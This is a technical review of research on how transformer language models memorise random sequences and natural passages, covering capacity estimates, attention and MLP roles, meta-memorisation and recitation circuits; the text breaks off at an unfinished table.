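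A pretrained model starts at a disadvantage because it assigns higher probability to text that resembles its training data. Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, initially gave the 704-bit sequences an average codelength of 1,068 bits. Training had to remove the 364 excess bits before the measure counted anything as memorised. This is the guessing phase that Speicher and colleagues observed, expressed in bits, and it probably partly explains why pretrained models need extra exposures to memorise random strings.

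### What happens with real text

Morris and colleagues next trained models on 64-token pieces of FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web text, after removing duplicates. As the amount of text increased, total unintended memorisation rose until it neared the capacity measured on random data, and then fell.

The loss on unseen text showed double descent, meaning that it falls, rises and then falls again as a model or its dataset grows. The second fall began roughly where the information in the training text exceeded the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model can store each text separately until it runs out of room, and then has to save bits by learning regularities that many texts share. Those regularities also improve its predictions of unseen text.

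Exact recall also declined. With the largest datasets, the models completed training texts correctly about as often as unseen ones, so they could probably predict the remaining correct completions without a stored copy.

Part of the fall in unintended memorisation may come from how it was measured, because the reference model was stronger than the models under test. A small model could store 10 bits about a passage and still score zero if its weaker general predictions added 20 bits to the encoding of that passage.

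Large training runs leave very little capacity for each text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. The 500 billion tokens in the longer *Hubble* runs carry about 1,500 billion bits, assuming 3 bits per token. If the model's capacity were divided evenly, each 64-token passage would get less than 4 bits, but a complete copy needs 192. A model can therefore store a whole passage only by devoting far more capacity to it than to the average passage, and the most common reason this happens is that the passage is repeated in the training data.

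In the FineWeb experiments, the texts with the rarest words had the highest unintended memorisation. Zhang and colleagues' own measure similarly gave high scores to foreign-language text and flattened tables. This is partly because a text's maximum possible score is its codelength under the reference model. A text that is hard to predict can therefore score higher than an easy one, even if the model recites both.

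Tan and colleagues measured how stored bits accumulate with repetition by fine-tuning (further training an existing model) with an adapter. The data contained random eight-digit identifiers of 26.4 bits each, and training made three passes over it. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. A test of exact recall would probably miss the 4.5 bits stored after one appearance. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same kind of adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, which the base model could mostly solve already. This adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, or a tenth of a bit per answer.

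Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) dispute the idea that models memorise first and generalise only when their capacity is full. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, they trained small transformers on six-token sentences from an artificial grammar. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.44 bits to encode each sentence, and one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.93. If a model averages fewer than 20.93 bits on its training sentences, it has stored information specific to them. Early in training, the averages for training and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits. Later, and only in the larger models, the average for training sentences fell below that level while unseen sentences became harder to predict.

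The two findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues compared trained models across datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed single models through training. Memorising sentences from the artificial grammar also had little benefit. Half of its two million possible sentences were in the training data, so knowing exactly which ones could save at most one more bit per sentence on average, compared with 14.5 bits for learning the grammar.

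### Counterfactual and contextual memorisation

The choice of reference matters because the same text can be predictable to one model and not to another. Ghosh and colleagues compare this to learning a German paragraph by heart, where an English speaker has more to memorise than a German speaker.

Counterfactual and contextual memorisation both compare a model trained on a text with a model trained without it. The counterfactual score uses the second model's performance at the same point in training, and the contextual score uses its best performance at any point. Suppose that after five passes, the loss on the text is 2.0 bits a token for the first model and 2.5 for the second. The second model later reaches 1.8 just by learning the language. At five passes, the text counts as counterfactually memorised but not as contextually memorised. Ghosh and colleagues show that the contextual score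 can never be higher than the counterfactual one when both are calculated from loss.

Neither score measures bits of storage. If training halves the loss on both sequences in the earlier example, each gets a contextual score of 0.5, although the model has stored roughly 500 bits about the random sequence and 96 about the prose. The model is also much closer to reciting the prose, where its loss is now 1.5 bits a token, than the random sequence, where it is 7.8.

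Measures that subtract a reference can therefore rank texts in the opposite order from plain recall. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' artificial languages, the Mistral model memorised a common string after 6 passes, a less common one after 10 and a rare one after 12, judged by the fixed loss threshold of 0.2. By the counterfactual and contextual measures, it memorised the rare string first and the common one last. Common strings share more grammatical rules with the rest of the data, so a model can predict them well without having trained on them. This pattern did not hold in one of the languages they tested.

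The measures also respond differently to more data. As Ghosh and colleagues enlarged the training set, plain recall of repeated strings rose while contextual memorisation fell, because the model learned the language better.

Natural text shows a similar conflict. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and counterfactual memorisation among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, whereas recall increases with duplication. Recall is more useful for judging what a model might leak, while the difference in bits is more useful for estimating how much it has stored, provided that the reference model was trained on none of the copies.

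### Cost and location

A difference in codelength is only weak evidence about where the model stores the sequences, because codelengths are calculated from the model's output probabilities, and very different sets of weights can produce the same probabilities.

Tan and colleagues showed that both attention and MLP layers can store random sequences. MLP layers seem to store them more efficiently. When adapters of nearly equal size, about 37,000 parameters, were trained on one or the other in a small model, the MLP adapter stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the attention adapter 2.03. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where MLP adapters stored 2.27 bits per parameter and attention adapters 0.53, though the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate.

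Random sequences also aren't large enough to need a separate region. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a typical MLP neuron has 8,192 incoming and outgoing weights. At 3.6 bits each, those weights could hold about 29,000 bits, enough for 29 of the random sequences or 150 of the prose passages. The 3.6 figure is an average over whole networks, and a single neuron may not reach it. But a five-to-one difference in size is small compared with the space available in a large model.

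A model can store the prose in 192 bits only if its general knowledge of language supplies the other 807. Recall would then depend on the components that handle grammar and vocabulary, and damage to them would disrupt it. General knowledge of language doesn't reduce the number of bits the model has to store for a random sequence.

However, training does not necessarily produce the solution that uses fewer bits. A network could store a sonnet token by token, as if it were random, and the sonnet's unintended memorisation score would be the same. Distinguishing these two forms of storage requires experiments inside the network, such as ablation.

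## How does a transformer store a sequence with no structure?

In a small transformer trained on random bits, the attention heads appear to turn the opening bits of a sequence into a signature, a list of numbers that identifies the sequence, and the MLP layer appears to store which bits follow each signature. The heads can also produce signatures for sequences the model has never trained on, so the same heads work for every sequence. Recalling a random string therefore depends on heads that the model developed by memorising other strings, even though the string has no content in common with the rest of the training data.

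Most of the evidence comes from *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, by Alex Nguyen, Kenneth Norman and Gautam Reddy.

### 100,000 random sequences

Nguyen and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits, each an independent coin flip, and trained transformers to predict each bit from the ones before it. Accuracy reliably above 50% therefore comes from memorising.

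The sequences were ranked, and each was drawn with a probability proportional to 1/rank to imitate natural data, where a few items are common and most are rare. The top sequence makes up about 8% of draws. In a run of 80,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, it appears about 1.7 million times and the rarest sequence appears about 17 times.

Some of the models had 12 layers, like a small GPT-2. Others had a single attention layer followed by one MLP block, which makes it easier to tell what each part does. A sequence counted as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, averaged over all positions. This threshold is strict, because even a perfect memory would score only a little above 90% on most sequences. It takes about 17 bits to single out one of 100,000 sequences, and until then the model is mostly guessing.

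### Key-value and associative memories

The comparison between MLP layers and key-value memories is older. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the formula for an MLP layer, leaving out constant terms:

MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the residual stream at one position. Each row of K is a key, which contains one neuron's incoming weights, and the matching row of V is the value, which contains that neuron's outgoing weights. The function f typically sets negative values of x·Kᵀ to zero.

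Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and retrieved the training passages that activated each key most strongly. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key, for example, responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases". But a single neuron rarely determined the prediction. A typical input activated 10–50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron.

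Random bits have no recurring patterns of this kind, so the model has to store arbitrary pairs. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show how one matrix of weights can hold many pairs at once. An associative memory is a store that returns one item when given another item linked to it. Suppose that each input i has a random vector eᵢ of length 1, and that its correct output has a vector uᵢ. The matrix is a sum with one term per pair:

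W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Multiplying W by e₁ gives u₁ plus interference from every other pair. The interference is small because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. As long as it stays small enough, u₁ is still the best match among the possible outputs. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of pairs such a matrix or an MLP can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of weights.

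In this scheme, storing each pair changes nearly every weight in the matrix, so an MLP layer can store a sequence without dedicating any neurons to it.

### Tests of the division of labour

Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer models on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps, then on a new set for another 40,000. By the end, the models had forgotten the first set. They then combined the final attention weights with the MLP weights saved just before the switch to the second set. Without further training, this hybrid recalled the first set with above-chance accuracy. The old MLP weights must therefore have held information about particular sequences, and the newer attention heads must have produced signatures that those weights could still use. Any shortfall from full recall may have occurred because the heads changed their signatures somewhat after the switch, or because they had stored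 part of the first set themselves.

As a parallel, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes MLPs built to hold a given set of facts, which transformers then used for recall. The transformers scored over 99% on a measure of whether the facts came from the MLP and not from the attention weights, but only after changes to the architecture, such as removing the residual connections.

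Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the signatures directly. At intervals during a model's training, they gave it 1,000 sequences it had never trained on and recorded the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP at 25 positions. They then trained linear classifiers to identify the sequence from these outputs. The classifiers that used attention outputs were over 80% accurate early in the model's training and kept improving. Those that used MLP outputs levelled off well below 50% and then got worse, probably because the MLP's output has to specify the next bit and doesn't need to identify the sequence. Since the sequences were new to the model, the attention layer must have used a general method to distinguish them.

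The attention patterns suggest that the model recognises each sequence from the bits at fixed positions. In a model with 16 heads, each head specialised in particular positions and kept reading from them as the model moved along the sequence. These positions were similar across sequences. For example, a head that reads bits 3, 8 and 15 supplies the same information when the model predicts bit 40 as when it predicts bit 90. The MLP can then learn one way to recognise each sequence instead of a different one for every position.

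To test whether better signatures make memorising easier, the team copied a model every 50 steps, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on new sequences for up to 1,000 steps. Copies whose attention outputs had identified sequences more accurately memorised the new sequences better. This is only a correlation, and later copies also started with more extensively trained MLP weights, which may have helped. Keeping the attention weights at zero throughout training had a clearer effect. The heads then supplied no information about particular positions, and the models failed to learn the training sequences at all.

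### Attention layers can store associations too

The architecture does not require this division between attention and MLPs. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, provided it has enough of the weights it uses. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) proves that a layer of attention heads can memorise associations without any MLP.

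Attention layers can store facts without MLP layers, but they seem to need more repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed every MLP layer from GPT-2-style models and trained them on synthetic biographies. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, these models stored about as many bits per parameter as complete models. With 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

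In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) left some weights at their random starting values and trained the rest to memorise about 262,000 random key-value pairs.

| Weights left at random values | Pairs memorised | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.98 |
| Attention weights that choose which positions to read | 69% | 2.25 |
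| MLP weights | 19% | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLP halved the number of trainable weights, which accounts for some of the lost accuracy, but each remaining trainable weight also stored less. Freezing the attention weights that choose positions removed 8% of the trainable weights, but the model lost 31% of the pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLP layers do most of the memorising but work with attention.

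A random choice of positions worked fairly well here because the keys were short. A model that has to recognise a 100-bit sequence from a partial view probably gains more from learning which positions to use. These experiments suggest that training puts most associations in the MLP because storage there is more efficient, as Tan and colleagues also found with adapters.

### Meta-memorisation

When Nguyen and colleagues switched a model to new random sequences, its accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training, for both common and rare sequences. They call this meta-memorisation, meaning that practice at memorising random sequences makes a model quicker to memorise others. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some sequences after a single presentation, though on average sequences needed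 more. Speicher and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained pretrained language models on a series of random strings.

The models also speed up without a switch. Rare sequences come up less often, so a model usually memorises them later in training, and by then it needs fewer presentations. Nguyen and colleagues use this pattern to estimate how fast memorising accelerates. Let pₖ be the probability of drawing the sequence of rank k, and nₖ the number of presentations it needs:

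pₖ ∝ k^(−ρ), with ρ = 1 by design

nₖ ∝ k^(−α), with α ≈ 0.7 for 12-layer models and α ≈ 0.85 for one-layer models

At α = 0.7, a sequence that is ten times rarer needs only a fifth as many presentations. Now suppose that the number of bits a model stores per presentation grows with training time t as t^β. The total it could store from one presentation per step then grows as t^(β+1). The exponent β follows in three steps:

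1. The model memorises sequence k at time τₖ ≈ nₖ/pₖ, which is proportional to k^(ρ−α).
2. By that time, it has stored an amount proportional to pₖ × τₖ^(β+1) about the sequence. This must come to 100 bits whatever the rank, so τₖ^(β+1) is proportional to 1/pₖ, or k^ρ.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives (ρ − α)(β + 1) = ρ, and therefore β = α/(ρ − α).

β is about 2.3 (0.7/0.3) for 12-layer models and about 5.7 (0.85/0.15) for one-layer models. Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the bits stored per presentation by about 5 in the 12-layer models and about 50 in the one-layer models.

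These values are rough because the formula is very sensitive to α when α is close to 1. Changing α from 0.85 to 0.9 raises β from 5.7 to 9. An α near 1 also means that a model memorises common and rare sequences at nearly the same time. This could happen if it memorised almost nothing until its heads produced usable signatures, then quickly memorised most sequences. It is hard to tell such a jump from steady acceleration using the fit, so the switch to new sequences is better evidence that practice helps.

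The exponent was about the same for models of every size, but in larger models the acceleration extended to rarer sequences. Nguyen and colleagues propose that larger models memorise faster because their heads can pass more information to the MLP. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye found that small transformers took longer to memorise random labels when the data filled more of their capacity. By their formula, a model needs about 1,030 passes when the data fill 40% of its capacity, but only about 110 when they fill 20%. This may also explain some of the advantage of size, but not why a model gets faster with practice, since its size stays the same.

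*For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* (Panwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models may memorise later than smaller ones when patterns in the data are weak or absent, an effect it calls overthinking. It is unclear why this result differs from that of Nguyen and colleagues.

### A simplified model of the mechanism

To check whether this division of labour could produce meta-memorisation, Nguyen and colleagues built a much simpler system around an associative memory. The memory is a queue of up to 3,000 sequences of 50 bits each. Training adds every new sequence to the end of the queue and, once the queue is full, drops the oldest. The system predicts a bit as follows:

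1. It compresses the bits seen so far into a short list of numbers, q, by taking several weighted averages of them. These averages play the part of attention heads, and there are far fewer of them than bits in a sequence.
2. It compresses each stored sequence μ into a key of the same length, k_μ.
3. It compares q with every key and gives each stored sequence a probability, π_μ = exp(η q·k_μ) / Σ exp(η q·k_ν). The sum runs over all stored sequences ν, and a larger η favours the best match more strongly.
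4. It adds up the probabilities of the stored sequences that have a 1 in the next position. If three sequences have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first and last have a 1 next, the probability of a 1 is 0.8.

Training adjusts only the two compression steps. When Nguyen and colleagues switched the system to new sequences, its accuracy fell to chance and then recovered faster than it had first risen. The recovery was steeper with more heads. In another version, they trained the system to retrieve the right sequence and then froze both compression steps at the switch. Accuracy dropped but remained comparable to its earlier level, so the compression the system learned on one set of sequences also worked on another.

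In the simplified model, reusable signatures and a separate memory are enough to produce the effect. This does not establish that a transformer works the same way, because the model's designers built in the separation. The model also stores a sequence instantly, whereas a transformer has to write into weights that already hold other sequences. Nichani and colleagues make fast storage plausible by showing that, for a simplified loss, a single step of gradient descent produces the matrix W described above. If the heads already supply distinct signatures, one update might add a new association without much damage to the old ones.

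### Why the capacity estimate is low

Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of sequences a model memorised grew in proportion to its number of parameters. At 100 bits per sequence, capacity is about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit per parameter for 12-layer models. Morris and colleagues estimate 3.6 bits per parameter.

The scoring probably explains some of the difference. Morris and colleagues count every bit that a model saves, while Nguyen and colleagues count the full 100 bits for a sequence that reaches the 90% threshold and nothing for one that falls below it. Their scoring therefore overcounts sequences that only just pass, and it may miss many bits that their models stored about partly memorised rare sequences.

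Training probably matters too. The rarest sequences appeared only a few times in training, and the loss was still falling slowly at the end. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored half as many bits per parameter with 100 exposures per fact as with 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues also used one learning rate for all sizes, and their largest models failed to converge. Dong and colleagues searched for good training settings and weighted every pair equally. Their fully trained model stored 2.98 bits per parameter, and its capacity may be higher because it had memorised every pair. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits on the same kind of task.

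Song and Ye's estimate of about 0.8 bits is also low, perhaps because they trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Both discourage memorisation. None of these studies varies the scoring, sampling and training settings one at a time, so we cannot tell how much each contributes.

### Random bits and models that know language

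In Nguyen and colleagues' models, every random sequence depends on the same attention heads. Damaging those heads would probably impair recall of all the sequences, even if the MLP weights were intact. Random strings are therefore unlikely to be self-contained items that an engineer could delete without changing shared parts of the model. But these models only memorise, so they cannot show whether a language model uses the same heads for random strings as for grammar or meaning.

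Learning a language does seem to help a model memorise random data. *Memorization for Good* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-2 had only 1,000 adjustable parameters. The pretrained model could still memorise random bytes perfectly, while a version with random starting weights could not memorise texts efficiently under the same limit. Tan and colleagues found that pretraining does not increase capacity, so it probably makes a model's capacity easier to use. Neither experiment identifies the components responsible.

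A language model can also lower its loss in ways that random bits do not allow. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines models trained on sequences from several Markov chains, which are random processes where each state depends on the one before. A model can memorise the chains and identify which one it is reading, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. With enough different chains, the models learned to estimate the probabilities without first memorising the chains. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using such data to test whether meta-memorisation becomes stronger or weaker when a model can also learn general rules.

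Competition of this sort may be why language models do not get steadily better at memorising during training. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that they memorise new sequences most easily 10–20% of the way through, but also evidence that later checkpoints memorise more easily. It suggests that ease of memorisation depends on how much capacity is left, how well the model has learned the language, and what other data compete for space.

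The tests that separated attention from the MLP used one-layer models, where attention always comes first. In a deeper model, the heads in later layers take input that includes the output of earlier MLP layers, so a signature could contain stored information. Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last layer of a model near its storage capacity can destroy much more than that layer's share of the facts, which suggests that recall depends on several layers working together.

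## How does a transformer reproduce a memorised natural passage?

When a language model reproduces a memorised passage of prose, it seems to retrieve some of the words from stored information about that passage and predict the rest from its general knowledge of language. It is less clear how much the model relies on the stored information. The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who replaced internal states within a model and copied states from one model to another. They tested a mixture of prose and shuffled text, so their results alone do not show how the two differ.

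### Replacing the prompt's internal states

Huang and colleagues tested whether each recited token depends on the model's internal states for the prompt, meaning the residual stream at each layer and position:

1. They gave a model a prompt that made it recite a memorised sequence, and stopped just before the token they wanted to test.
2. They gave the same model a random passage from the Pile and recorded the residual stream at one layer and one position.
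3. They returned to the recitation and put the recorded state in place of the prompt's own state at the same layer and position.
4. They checked whether the model still produced the memorised token.

If replacing an internal state changes the predicted token, the token depends on that state. Researchers repeated this test at every layer and prompt position, using 50 sequences they had inserted into the training data of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

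Many recited tokens did not depend on any single state in the prompt, and the share of such tokens rose as the recitation went on. These tokens often depended on nearby words instead, in ways that resemble syntax. For example, a direct object depended on the verb before it, and a closing bracket on the opening one. Pythia-6.9B gave similar results on 50 sequences from its original training data.

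When a recited token did depend on the prompt, it depended mostly on states in the middle layers, which tend to represent meaning more than the exact token. Evidence from rewording prompts also suggests that meaning matters more than exact wording. Pythia-6.9B still continued the first sentence of *Harry Potter* correctly when the prompt was changed to say that the Dursleys lived at number ten, or in Oak Street. It failed when "proud" was replaced with "glad", but recited correctly from another version that used "delighted" and changed several other words. No single word or phrase was essential, and substitutes with a similar meaning worked more often than random ones.

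Huang and colleagues conclude that a model may memorise only some of the tokens and fill in the gaps by ordinary prediction. But a token that doesn't depend on the prompt can still come from memory. Once the model has recited twenty tokens, they may be enough to identify the passage, just as Speicher and colleagues' models could continue a memorised random string from a short run of letters. Replacing one state at a time can also miss a token's dependence on the prompt if several positions carry the same information. The safer conclusion is that no single state in the prompt encodes the whole passage.

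### Copying states into a model that never saw the text

The second experiment used 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences to test Huang and colleagues' treated model and its control, which had not trained on the inserted sequences. The team set aside the tokens that the control predicted without help, about 25% of the total, and asked what the control would need to produce the rest.

For the MLP in layer 5, for example, the researchers give both models the same prompt and copy states from the treated model into the control in three ways.

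| Version | States copied from the treated model | How the control gets its MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| None | The residual stream from layer 4 and the attention output of layer 5, but not the MLP's input | Its own MLP, working on its own input |
| Input | The same, plus the MLP's input | Its own MLP, working on the treated model's input |
| Output | The same, plus the MLP's output | Copied from the treated model |

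For each version, they count how often the control's next token is the memorised one. If these shares are p_none, p_in and p_out, the reuse ratio R is:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

R is the improvement when the control computes the MLP output with its own weights, divided by the improvement from copying the treated model's MLP output. If the shares were 10%, 40% and 60%, R would be (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 60%. The calculation for an attention layer is similar. R is meaningful only where copying the output makes a substantial difference.

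R was above 50% for most attention and MLP layers, so in more than half of the cases where copying a layer's output produced the memorised token, the control's own version of that layer could do the same, although the control had never trained on the sequence. The exceptions were the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, where R was around 30%. Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store some of the memorised information. To check that the two models' states were compatible, they copied the residual stream after the last layer, and the control produced the memorised token 85% of the time.

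A high R does not rule out a small store in the lower layers. If the treated model has already retrieved the next word by layer 4, the states copied at layer 8 will contain it, and the layer-8 weights of either model can pass it on. R would then be high in all the later layers even though the control could not have retrieved the word on its own.

The copied states could make the control model produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the memorised information is spread across tokens. The control may also have been unable to continue because its weights did not contain the passage.

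In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained only some of the weights and kept the rest at their pretrained values. When a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, a model with frozen attention heads still memorised runs of 40 tokens on average, about 80% as long as those memorised by a model that could change all its weights. At one in 50,000, neither training the MLP layers alone nor training attention alone was enough. Attention patterns learned from ordinary text are therefore largely adequate for memorising new sequences that repeat often enough. The team also concludes that the MLP layers are strictly necessary. That is less certain, because attention heads hold only 17% of this model's weights and the MLP layers 35%, so training attention alone left much less capacity for storage.

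### Prose and shuffled text in the same tests

All these experiments pooled original passages with shuffled ones, which makes the figures hard to apply to prose. If a third of the 2,000 tokens came from shuffled sequences and the control predicted none of those, it would have predicted about 37% of the prose tokens, not 25%. R could also differ between the two kinds of text, and the pooled result would not show it.

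Huang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that recited tokens in sequences with no clear structure depended on more of the prompt's tokens than in structured ones, and that those prompt tokens were relatively rare. This fits their finding that models memorise longer runs of prose than of shuffled text, since shuffled text gives a model few cues other than the tokens that identify the sequence.

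### Rare words as a way of identifying a passage

Rare words also matter in natural text. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) examined 442 passages of 100 tokens that GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers, completes exactly from the first 50. The researchers replaced each token of the prompt in turn with a random one. For many passages, a few distinctive tokens had a much larger effect than the rest, even when they came early. In one prompt, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end made the model's exact continuation 45 tokens shorter.

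After such a change, the model usually produced other text that was grammatical and made sense. For instance, a sign-up notice for a political newsletter turned into a description of the newsletter. This suggests that ordinary prediction takes over when recall fails. On average, though, changing a token disrupted memorised passages less than unmemorised ones, perhaps because an unmemorised passage has many almost equally likely continuations.

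To find which weights were involved, Stoehr and colleagues computed gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Memorised passages had smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicted them well, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers. The paper is inconsistent about absolute sizes in those layers, so only the relative pattern is reliable. They then looked for weights that, if changed, would disrupt memorised passages but not other text. The most prominent of these belonged to head 2 in layer 1.

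This head attends mainly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention to a token and the token's frequency in the corpus. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a passage's rare words into a signature and use it to look up what comes next. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar arrangement in models trained on random bits, except that those heads attend to fixed positions. Random bits contain no rare words, so only position can determine where the heads attend.

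The head is probably not reserved for memorised text, since the correlation comes from the whole collection of passages, most of which the model had not memorised. It may be a general-purpose head that picks out informative words. A different method, which copied activations between original and altered prompts, also pointed to other components. The passages the paper lists as representative are sign-up notices, a trademark notice and web-page code, so we may not learn much from them about how a model recites a novel.

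### Starting a recitation and continuing it

The parts of a model that start a recitation may differ from those that keep it going. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for both in GPT-Neo 125M by searching for circuits, small sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that account for a particular behaviour. They began with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model had memorised and shortened each prompt until the model no longer recited the passage. This located the token at which the model's new output first differed from the memorised text.

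The researchers found a circuit of 141 connections for starting a recitation, 0.43% of the roughly 32,500 in the model. A circuit of 14 connections seemed enough for continuing one. To test whether the larger circuit also controlled continuation, they gave the model a prompt that had already reached the memorised continuation. They replaced the signals in the 141 connections with signals from a prompt whose last token led to a different continuation. The model then predicted the memorised next token only 12% of the time, down from 97%. The 14-connection circuit performed much worse at starting a recitation.

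Lasy and colleagues propose that a small trigger circuit starts recall, while the passage is stored more widely. This could explain why they could stop recitation easily, although Stoehr and colleagues had found memorised passages hard to disrupt. Using circuits found on Wikipedia text, Lasy and colleagues could also stop recitation of code and general web pages. Inducing recitation was harder. On web pages, copying signals through the 14-connection circuit raised the model's accuracy on the memorised token only from 5% to 24%.

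The method may partly explain why these circuits are so small. In the continuation test, the two prompts differ only in their last token, so the 14 connections may do little more than carry the identity of that token. Lasy and colleagues doubt that such a small circuit is the complete mechanism. Both circuits also performed poorly when the team replaced the signals with zeros or averages instead of signals from the matched prompt. Many of the paper's examples are short athlete biographies written in stock phrases, and the team tested only one small model.

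### Early and late layers

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* covers 20 models from six families, including Pythia and three generations of OLMo. One of its experiments added random noise to the residual stream in the first layer. Attention heads in later layers partly returned to their normal behaviour, but they recovered less on memorised text. Reciting a passage therefore appears to need more precise internal states than producing ordinary text.

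The comparison also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. For both memorised and unmemorised text, the probability of the correct token rose slowly through the early layers and then jumped in the later ones, but it reached much higher values for memorised text. The paper proposes that the early layers find and prepare the memorised content, and the later layers turn it into a prediction as they do for any other text.

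More recent evidence also suggests that memorised English is learned mainly in the lower layers. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced how training reduced the loss on memorised sequences in Pythia models. They removed code and repetitive sequences, which left mostly natural English. Training on a memorised sequence pushed the weights in directions that improved the model's prediction of that sequence, most strongly in the lower layers.

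After 10,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B's top prediction was already correct for over 80% of the tokens in the sequences it eventually memorised. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. Models therefore seem to memorise passages while they are still learning the language, not only afterwards. The study used 32 sequences of each type and simulated training updates from saved checkpoints instead of following the original run.

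Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation. In Pythia and GPT-Neo models, they bypassed the attention in one layer at a time, so that each position could read only from itself. In the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers, this greatly reduced memorisation but hardly affected scores on tests of reasoning and language. In the early layers, it damaged general ability as well.

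The two findings are compatible if early layers retrieve the content and later layers help to produce it. Damaging the early layers gives little information about what they store, because a model that can no longer process language cannot recite either. An exact-match test is also unusually sensitive to small errors. If damage leaves each token with a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the model will complete only about 22% of 50-token passages exactly, though its score on a multiple-choice test might barely change. A drop in exact recitation alone therefore does not show that the damaged layer contained the passage.

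### Attention heads shared between passages

The 20-model comparison measured each attention head's importance for recitation by replacing the head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and counting how many recited tokens changed. The most important heads were largely the same for different passages of one type, such as two passages of code, but overlapped much less between types. In Pythia-12B, the top fifths of heads for two different types overlapped by about 15%, compared with 11% for heads chosen at random.

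In most models, a few attention heads were important for nearly every type of text. They made up about 1.4% of the heads in OLMo3-32B, while Pythia-12B had none that were important for every type. The comparison ranked heads only on memorised passages, so these heads could serve memorisation itself or could equally be ones that the model needs for all text. The pattern of important layers was similar within model families but differed between them.

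Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, searched for heads that a model could do without when predicting Wikipedia text, then removed them all at once. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. The model could still recite 473 of the 5,540 sequences it had recited from 32-token prompts before the removal. Its predictions of other Wikipedia text improved slightly.

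Removing the same number of heads at random also stopped most recitation, but it ruined the model's general predictions. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro got a different set of heads when they chose them using a different language test, but removing that set also sharply reduced recitation. They conclude that memorisation is spread across many heads. Their results also suggest that recitation uses heads that the model doesn't need for ordinary prediction of such text.

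On memorised text, heads were also more likely to put nearly all their attention on one position, and different heads were more likely to focus on the same one. This may be how the heads together make the model so confident of the next token. After the removal, the average gap between the raw scores of GPT-2-XL's top two tokens fell from 7.7 to 3.9 on memorised text, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 on other text.

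Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that these results do not prove that the attention pattern causes recitation. They did not compare memorised passages with equally predictable unmemorised ones, so some of the pattern may come from predictability. Better predictions on Wikipedia also do not guarantee that the model kept its other abilities, since the search chose heads to suit that kind of text.

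### Free text and model size

If a model uses its knowledge of language to rebuild prose, models with better language skills should memorise more prose. The 20-model comparison found some evidence for this. It divided memorised sequences into structured text such as code, semi-structured text such as legal documents, and free text, and free text made up a larger share of them in larger models.

| Model family | Smaller model | Free text as a share of memorised sequences | Larger model | Free text as a share of memorised sequences |
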